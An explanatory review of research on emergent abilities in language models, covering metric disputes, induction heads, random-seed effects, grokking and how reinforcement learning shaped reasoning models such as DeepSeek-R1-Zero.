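The strongest reply was *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The researchers compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same design, and tested them on 12 tasks.

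Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size or training time. This fits the later finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same text follow the same curve. On eight of the tasks, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Two of the four were collections of exam questions, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. The others were GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and its Chinese translation.

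If an ability appears only when a model's loss falls below 2.2, it would seem to require a certain model size whenever a developer trains a series of models on the same number of tokens. The larger models reach a lower loss, so only those above a certain size get below 2.2. A smaller model could still reach that loss if it were trained on more text. This would explain why size could seem decisive in one family of models and not in another.

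Du and colleagues tested whether the scoring had caused the flat stretch by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two measures that give partial credit. The first, the probability of the correct option, stayed near 25% until the loss reached the threshold. The second, the Brier score that Schaeffer's team had used, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argued that this improvement did not reflect knowledge.

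A model that ignores the questions and always gives option A a probability of 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5 on questions with four equally common answers, where the score is summed over the four options and lower is better. If it gives every option 25% instead, the score improves to 0.75 because the model is less confident, even though it has learned nothing about the questions. Progress on the exam therefore begins only when the score falls below 0.75, which happened at about the same loss as the rise in accuracy.

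The loss on the correct answer can mislead in the same way. A model might at first give each of the letters A to D a probability of 1%, then learn that one of them must come next and give each 25%. Its loss on the correct letter falls from 4.6 to 1.4, but it is still guessing. A smooth curve for this loss is therefore weak evidence that the model is steadily getting better at the exam. A score for multiple-choice questions has to measure whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones.

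Du and colleagues also reinterpreted the LaMDA results. They calculated that, on the four tasks Schaeffer's team plotted, only the largest model had a better Brier score than a uniform guess, so the ability could have appeared abruptly after all. Their calculation depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer's team scaled the scores.

Their evidence has several weaknesses. They tried the partial-credit scores only on the two sets of exam questions. For the word problems, they counted only exactly right final answers, so the metric may still explain those jumps. The threshold comes almost entirely from three long training runs, of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The 28 smaller runs used at most 500 billion tokens and stayed close to guessing on all four tasks.

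The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this experiment, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the text. The experiment included no mixture-of-experts models and no networks other than transformers. The curve bent at the threshold, and scores then climbed gradually. This bend makes the ability hard to predict from weaker models, but it is not the sudden leap that the word "emergent" had come to suggest.

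The researchers suspected that the four tasks behaved differently because those tasks are harder. The multiple-choice format cannot fully explain the difference, since scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, whereas MMLU requires the model to have learned the facts already.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

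The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases. They cite studies that found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

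*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. The objection that sudden jumps are an effect of pass-or-fail scoring doesn't easily apply to these measures, because none of them is scored that way.

However, much of this newer evidence comes from following one model through its training, while Wei's claim was about finished models of different sizes. A model can learn something abruptly during training without the ability appearing abruptly at a particular size, since a smaller model might learn the same thing later in its training. The two kinds of jump are connected if the ability depends on the loss, as Du and colleagues believe, but that has to be shown for each task.

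*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) agrees with Schaeffer and proposes a test of the claim. Researchers would score models of several sizes with both an all-or-nothing metric and a continuous one, then use the smaller models' continuous scores to predict where the all-or-nothing score would jump. If the continuous score also jumped, the metric could not be the cause. But the continuous scores it suggests include the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer, and Du's examples show that these can improve while a model is still guessing. The result could therefore depend on which continuous score the researchers chose.

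The metric explanation is most convincing for long answers that have to match exactly, such as the results of multi-digit arithmetic, where the same outputs give a jump under one score and a smooth curve under another. It is less convincing for exams like MMLU, where even the probability of the right option stayed flat for a long time. Neither Schaeffer's nor Du's experiments settle whether it holds for chain-of-thought prompting. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a real jump should persist when the metric, prompt and selection of questions change, and researchers should be able to link it to a change in how the model works internally.

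### Why a smooth improvement can still surprise users

Even if every jump disappeared under a better metric, users would still notice sudden changes, because they often need the whole answer to be right. A modest improvement in accuracy on each step can then make a useless product reliable. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 50 steps without an error. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes 0.5% of its tasks. At 98% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%.

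Developers also release only a few models a year, so users see widely spaced points on the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether people's own judgements of a model have such thresholds.

Tests of dangerous abilities often use all-or-nothing scores, which is reasonable because an attack on a computer system that fails at the last step does less harm than one that succeeds. But a model can score zero whether it is nowhere near succeeding or already gets most of the steps right. Claude Opus 4.6's score of zero in Anthropic's tests of exploiting software flaws may have hidden partial progress.

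## What changes inside the network when an ability appears

Test scores alone often can't show whether an ability appeared suddenly, so researchers have compared a model's checkpoints to see what changed inside it. They have also repeated training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that set random elements such as the starting parameters.

### Induction heads

The best-understood case is the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a model receives the tokens "cup moon nine cup moon". General knowledge of English doesn't help predict the next token, but the repetition suggests "nine". A transformer can make this prediction with two attention heads in different layers.

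The head in the earlier layer gives almost all its weight to the token just before the current one and copies that token into the current vector. The vector at "nine" then records that "moon" came before it. The induction head, in the later layer, compares the query of the final "moon" with keys that describe what came before each token. Only "nine" has "moon" before it. If the comparison gives a score of 5 for "nine" and 0 for each of the other four tokens, the attention formula gives "nine" a weight of 0.97. The head then copies "nine" forward, which raises the probability that "nine" comes next. This works for any sequence of tokens, including those that never occurred in training.

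Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through their training at Anthropic, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had processed about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, and it stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that a model gives the correct 500th token a probability that is, on geometric average, about 49% higher than the one it gives the correct 50th.

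Induction heads formed in the same short period, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. The models' predictions also changed as one would expect. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, they got better at predicting repeated mentions of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues changed the network to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear at the same time. A one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads in the usual way, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. The researchers let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key, which made the earlier head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning they had previously lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training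 than usual.

Olsson and colleagues also switched off individual heads in finished models. In small models that consisted only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning depended on the induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models of the normal design, and testing the largest models this way would have taken too much computation. For the largest models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. There were also some striking examples, such as a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences but also matched words across English, French and German versions of a text.

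Individual heads can change gradually even when the model improves suddenly. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp change.

After the change, a two-layer model scored about as high on Olsson's measure as the one with 13 billion parameters. This is puzzling because GPT-3 had shown that larger models learn much more from examples in a prompt. The measure must therefore miss much of what people usually mean by in-context learning.

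### The same ability at different times

When an ability appears during training can depend on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied open Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. The models trained on about 300 billion tokens. For each run, the researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the model solved a given task.

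One prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply that token. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times.

In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Probability is a continuous score, so an all-or-nothing metric cannot explain this jump. For most of training, however, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so an improvement spread over a billion tokens would still have looked instantaneous.

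Attention patterns changed at the same time. Before the leap, the relevant heads spread their weight fairly evenly over the prompt. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy.

To test whether this caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it. They gave both the same prompt and transplanted the later model's attention weights into the earlier model, one head at a time. The earlier model kept its own parameters, and each transplant changed only which tokens that head drew information from. They then transplanted the attention weights of the 16 heads with the greatest effect all at once, and this recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model therefore had not yet learned which tokens to attend to, but it could already do nearly everything else the task required.

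The method brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint, so it doesn't show that the rest was ready long before. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads using the same prompt they used to measure the improvement. But they got similar results on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

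Experiments with artificial data suggest why models can go so long without progress. Small transformers received 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more. Each new bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular earlier bits were 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and a model that has found only two of the right three predicts no better than chance, so its loss doesn't fall. The loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, just as attention settled on the right bits.

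When each output depended on eight bits instead of three, a transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. More attention heads also helped. The researchers suggest that each head can find a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one early. This could explain the advantage of larger models, since the 70-million-parameter Pythia model has 48 heads and the 410-million-parameter model has 384, but the researchers did not test that explanation in the language models.

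In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head forms in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context therefore makes this time about four times as long.

Some changes inside a network depend much less on luck. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token appeared at roughly the same checkpoints in every run of the smallest Pythia model. Barez and colleagues also cite a study in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although a few runs differed substantially. Baherwani's tests used single prompts. The timing varied between prompts even within one task, so an average over many prompts could vary less between runs.

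### How chance can look like a threshold

Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they can mistake luck for an effect of size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add long numbers, using 200 random seeds for each size. The numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. At many sizes, the models fell into two distinct groups, those that usually added the longer numbers correctly and those that usually failed.

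An invented example shows what follows from this. Suppose a successful model scores 95% and an unsuccessful one 5%, and larger models are more likely to succeed:

| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Average score over many seeds | 14% | 41% | 59% | 86% |
| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |

The average rises steadily, but the most common score jumps by 90 points between the second size and the third. A developer who trains one model of each size doesn't see the average. That developer has a 68% chance of finding a single jump from 5% to 95%, at any of the three steps, and a 28% chance of finding that some larger model fails at what a smaller one could do.

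The addition experiment gave a similar result. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of successful models rose more gradually. There was also a real threshold, because models with too few layers or heads never succeeded, whatever the seed. Some models just above that threshold succeeded, but most did so only at much larger sizes. A developer who trained only one model at each size could therefore greatly overestimate how large a model has to be to learn addition.

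Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, and the models still fell into two groups. The split therefore did not come from the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer's team blamed for most jumps.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train hundreds of large models, so they simulated separate training runs with Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models again on a mixture of news and exam questions from MMLU. They made 80 copies for each condition in the main experiment. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. With over 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached that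 score with only 10% exam questions.

Guessing on four-option questions gives a score of about 25%. The copies that scored near zero had not learned to answer with one of the four letters, so much of this jump came from learning to follow the format. The jumps on MMLU that Wei's and Du's teams reported started at the guessing level, and it is less clear that random variation explains those. The copies also shared most of their original parameters, so they may not vary as independently trained models would.

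The Qwen results complicate Du's finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities. The copies' losses formed one smooth cluster on the training mixture but several clusters on the exam questions. Two models near the point where an ability appears can therefore have nearly equal training loss but different abilities.

Chance can also decide which of two rules a model learns. In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, and every question in their training data fitted two rules. The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other is to move the first auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On sentences where the rules give different questions, most three-layer models scored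 around 70%. Six-layer models applied one rule more consistently. Most scored 100%, but in some runs the model learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

If the chance that a training run succeeds falls and then rises as models get larger, the average score follows a U-shaped curve. Zhao and colleagues found this when they trained models to count, with 250 seeds per size, and tested them on longer sequences than those used in training. As the models got wider, average accuracy dropped and then recovered. The successful models kept improving, and the average dropped only because a smaller share of runs succeeded. The experiment doesn't show that U-shaped curves in large language models have the same cause.

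### Many sudden gains in one smooth curve

If models learn individual abilities suddenly, their overall loss can still fall smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, which they called quanta. A unit might be a fact or a simple skill, and a model has either learned it or not. Models learn the most frequently useful units first, and the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th most common unit helps with a share of tokens proportional to

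k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that learning any unit lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. A model that has learned the first n units still has the extra loss from all the others. Adding up their frequencies gives

avoidable loss ∝ n^−α

If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, the number of units learned, n, is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss falls as a power law in that size. With α = 0.4, doubling the size removes about a quarter of the avoidable loss. Each newly learned unit suddenly lowers the loss on a few tokens but hardly changes the average.

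Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 tasks, some of which appeared far more often than others. In each task, a small network had to work out whether an odd number of three particular bits, out of 100, were 1. The network made no visible progress on a task at first, then improved rapidly, and it usually learned the more common tasks earlier. The average loss over all 500 tasks followed a power law.

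Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens takes several units, which larger models acquire one after another. But they had only one run per size, and they acknowledge that the random seed may have caused some of the sharp drops.

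They also tried to find the units in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters affected each prediction. Many groups had an understandable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that the theory predicted. The margin of error was at least 0.2, so this only weakly supports the theory. Baherwani's results support one unit more directly, since the Pythia models abruptly learned to continue numbered lists.

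The scaling laws provide another check, which the simple version of the theory fails. If the exponent for parameters is α, the theory predicts an exponent of α/(α+1) for training tokens. The corrected Chinchilla exponent for parameters is 0.35, which implies 0.26 for tokens, but the measured value is 0.37. Units probably differ in size and depend on one another, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out such dependence. They thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in separate units. Superposition, the explanation based on overlapping directions, doesn't require that assumption.

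### Grokking

Writers sometimes confuse these jumps with grokking, another kind of delayed improvement, in which a model memorizes its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works for new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in small networks trained on limited sets of calculations. Accuracy on new problems could rise from chance to perfect long after the networks had memorized the training set.

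In a typical example from *ExPLAIND* (2025), a transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. After about 800 training steps, it solved nearly all the problems it had trained on but almost none of the others. By step 1,939, it solved all of those others.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a network does the sum. The network represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds them by rotation, as a clock hand moves past twelve and starts again. It builds this method gradually while its accuracy on new problems is still low, and later removes the memorized answers. The change inside the network is much less sudden than the jump in its test score. The researchers could measure this progress only because they already knew the finished method.

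Barez and colleagues describe one explanation, in which the memorized answers and the general method compete. Developers often use weight decay, which keeps shrinking a model's parameters during training. This favours the general method, which can produce the right answers with smaller parameters. Grokking also depends on the details of training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, text and molecules, and eliminated it in the kind of calculation where Power's team had found it.

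The jumps in Baherwani's experiments differ from grokking because, before them, the models had not learned the task even on their training data. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes the same contrast. Its models trained on each example only once and did poorly on both training and test problems until they suddenly improved on both. Grokking needs a period in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, which usually requires many passes over a small dataset. Language models mostly see a passage once or a few times.

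Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless report something similar in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They tested ten checkpoints from its pretraining, after giving each a little instruction training. The loss on a group of training passages often settled at a low level well before scores rose on the most similar test questions. In the meantime, the model increasingly sent different passages through similar sequences of experts, which suggests that it was starting to process them in a shared way.

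They defined memorizing much more loosely than the original experiments did, counting a passage as memorized once its loss was low and stable, even if the model had not yet trained on it. A low loss on unseen text is already a form of generalization, so the delay they found may be an ordinary gap between predicting text and answering questions about it. Barez and colleagues conclude nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking experiments apply to large-scale pretraining.

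### From small models to large ones

Induction heads are a rare case in which an explanation from small models can be tested in larger ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shown by the examples in a prompt. Adding this output to the model's calculations can make the model perform the task without examples.

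Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model prompts with ten solved examples and disabled some of its attention heads by replacing their output with an average. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads also seemed to do some harm at first, but some heads were of both kinds. When the researchers disabled only induction heads that were not among the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did no worse than when random heads were disabled. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

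Olsson's measure gave the opposite result in models with more than 345 million parameters, where the benefit of having 500 tokens of context instead of 50 depended more on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had therefore explained how models use repetition in a long text, not how they learn a task from a few examples. The two abilities may still be connected, because many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler induction heads help the model learn the more complex function-vector heads, but they have not shown this.

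The gap between these experiments and the leading models is much larger. The largest model in Baherwani's study took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly 1/28,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The tasks were also elementary and did not involve post-training. Even if a model learns every component skill suddenly, a task such as repairing a large program may need so many skills that performance on it improves gradually.

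The role of chance is especially hard to check in a frontier model, because training it with ten different random seeds would cost ten times as much as training it once. In most of the small experiments, larger models succeeded more reliably, so luck probably has little effect on whether a frontier model can copy a sequence or continue a list. Luck could matter more for abilities that a model can only just learn. When one commercial model succeeds at a task that requires such an ability and its predecessor fails, we can't tell from a single training run of each how much of the difference is due to luck.

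## How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added new behaviour

In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text. Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which they write their own answers to problems and software checks whether the answers are right. At least one model trained this way began to check and correct its own work, although its developers had given it no examples of this.

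### Training a reasoning model

One of the most detailed public accounts comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. They describe the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. They started from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates good answers. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model received 32 problems in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 different answers to each. A fixed instruction told it to write out its reasoning before the final answer.
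2. A program scored the answers. It compared the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution and ran computer code on test cases. It also gave credit for following the required layout.
3. The training software compared each score with the scores of the other answers to the same problem: advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation.
4. The software changed the parameters so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage became likelier and those in answers with a negative advantage became less likely. It limited how far the model could move in one step.

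Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The right answers then have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The program does not check the reasoning. A useful step becomes more likely because it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. A pointless remark in a right answer is reinforced equally, so many attempts are needed to separate useful steps from pointless remarks. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps.

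### Compute for training and compute for answering

Reinforcement learning adds to a model's training compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the reinforcement learning compute for R1-Zero at 3.75% of what DeepSeek had used for pretraining. They also report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Much of this compute goes into generating answers. In a typical run of their own, 64 chips generated answers and 16 updated the parameters.

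A trained model can also use more compute each time it answers a question. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls this test-time scaling and defines it as extra computation with the parameters frozen. The model might write more reasoning steps, make several attempts or use more tools.

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7% without changing the model's parameters. The trained model also wrote much longer answers, so some of the first increase came from extra compute while answering.

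Such gains have limits. *s1* (2025), a study of test-time scaling, reported that a model reached 57% on the same competition with about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. With the methods tested in the study, results eventually stopped improving, or the method failed because the text reached the maximum length the model could handle.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's accuracy rose most on difficult problems. It soon reached 90% to 95% on the easier levels of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole training run.

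During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and they increasingly included checks of earlier steps and attempts at a different approach. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. Some of this increase may reflect the longer answers.

The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one solution the model wrote "Wait, wait" partway through its algebra, called this an "aha moment" and started to go through the problem again. Guo and colleagues present this as something the model developed on its own. But at step 8,200 they raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The higher limit may therefore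 also have contributed to the increase in "wait".

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. Its pretraining text was mostly in those two languages, and the scoring program didn't penalize switching between them. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but slightly lowered scores on programming problems.

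R1 itself is weaker evidence of untaught behaviour, because DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational style. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's vivid, first-person reasoning mainly reflects how DeepSeek chose to prepare these examples and doesn't show human-like intelligence.

Reinforcement learning made rechecking common in R1-Zero, but the behaviour probably came from pretraining. The pretraining text of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1-Zero was built on, contained a lot of worked reasoning, and some of its web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for similar behaviour in other base models (models that have only been pretrained). They drew 2,048 answers to each of the hardest AIME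 problems and examined some of the correct ones, which tended to be long and to include rechecking. They also cite three studies that trace such behaviour to pretraining.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company saw promising results in mid-2023, more than a year before it released o1. They came from a research project called RLSlow and convinced the team that this kind of training would keep working with more compute. He describes the training as "unlocking" the ability of pretrained models to reason in writing, which fits the view that pretraining had already supplied much of that ability. Pachocki gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

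### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether the results of reinforcement learning can be predicted. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 problems they had held back, and fitted this curve to the share of correct answers, R:

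R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

In Khatri and colleagues' longest run, a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of the run, leaving out the unstable beginning, and it predicted the second half closely. Its estimated ceiling was 64.5%, compared with 65.5% when they fitted the whole run. A power law fitted to the same first half gave a ceiling of 100%, which would mean the model could eventually solve every problem. When they left out more of the early results, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-shaped curve's stayed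 at 64.5%.

The value of B was about 1.7, so a model has made 76% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 91% at four times C_mid. Far beyond the midpoint, the curve becomes a power law much steeper than the one in pretraining. Five times the compute closes more than 90% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, whereas in pretraining it removes about a quarter of the avoidable loss. The first figure measures correct answers and the second measures prediction error. Still, a developer who keeps training the same model on the same problems soon has little left to gain.

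The scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann compare models of different sizes. Khatri's curve predicts how one training run will continue, with the model and problems fixed. Changing the setup can change the ceiling on performance. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, but made much less difference once the team had improved the rest of the method. Longer answers, more problems per step and a larger model also raised the ceiling. A mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

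Early results can be misleading. Runs with fewer problems per step sometimes looked better at first but were later overtaken. Some also stopped improving on other benchmarks while their scores on the held-back problems kept rising.

Newer work leaves the shape of the curve less certain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a steady one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Meta had reported steady growth of this kind for its model Muse Spark. Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, where the curves were often almost identical, and then trained for another 150 steps. The model trained only on mathematics followed the steady curve more closely. The one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. A score can't rise above 100%,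 so steady growth must end, but the early part of a run may not show when.

Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. The side effects of training were also hard to foresee. After a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model were trained on the same mathematics problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics.

Pretraining affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess to control both stages of training. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the loss after pretraining predicted final performance well. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. If this holds for language, more pretraining makes later reinforcement learning more productive.

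### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. To test this, Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts, called pass@k, is

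pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented example with two problems shows why this measure can reverse a comparison:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | almost 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve problem B.

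Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. The base models could also solve almost every AIME problem that their trained counterparts could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what this kind of training can achieve.

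With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems. They checked 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved and found that it had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the researchers checked this on only two problems. Distillation had a different effect. A model trained on R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because R1 supplied methods that the smaller model lacked.

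A plausible reason the range of solvable problems shrinks is that the model rarely gets a correct solution to learn from on problems it seldom solves, while training on other problems can make the rare correct approach even rarer. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, there is an 85% chance that all 16 answers in a training step are wrong. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar explanation and predicts that the losses occur mainly on problems the base model seldom solves.

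Later experiments contradict the idea of a fixed upper bound. Cheng and colleagues usually found the same pattern as Yue, especially in mathematics. But on the planning task BoxNet, training on mathematics raised a Qwen model's success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

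They also compared the methods that the model used before and after training, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 answers. The base model may still have been able to use the faster search, because a method that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing methods can either widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

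*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. During training, the model began to solve some of them, but it also lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. Here too, chance could explain some of the newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of solving it in the next 256 attempts without any training. In a more convincing second experiment, training only on problems that the base model had failed in all 8 attempts raised the pass@256 score above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

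The evidence for new abilities is stronger when a model can use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained agent's advantage over the base model grew with the number of attempts instead of disappearing. Most of the improvement came from how the agent used the information it retrieved, and little from what it searched for. However, the paper attributes this improvement to a shift towards strategies the base model already had.

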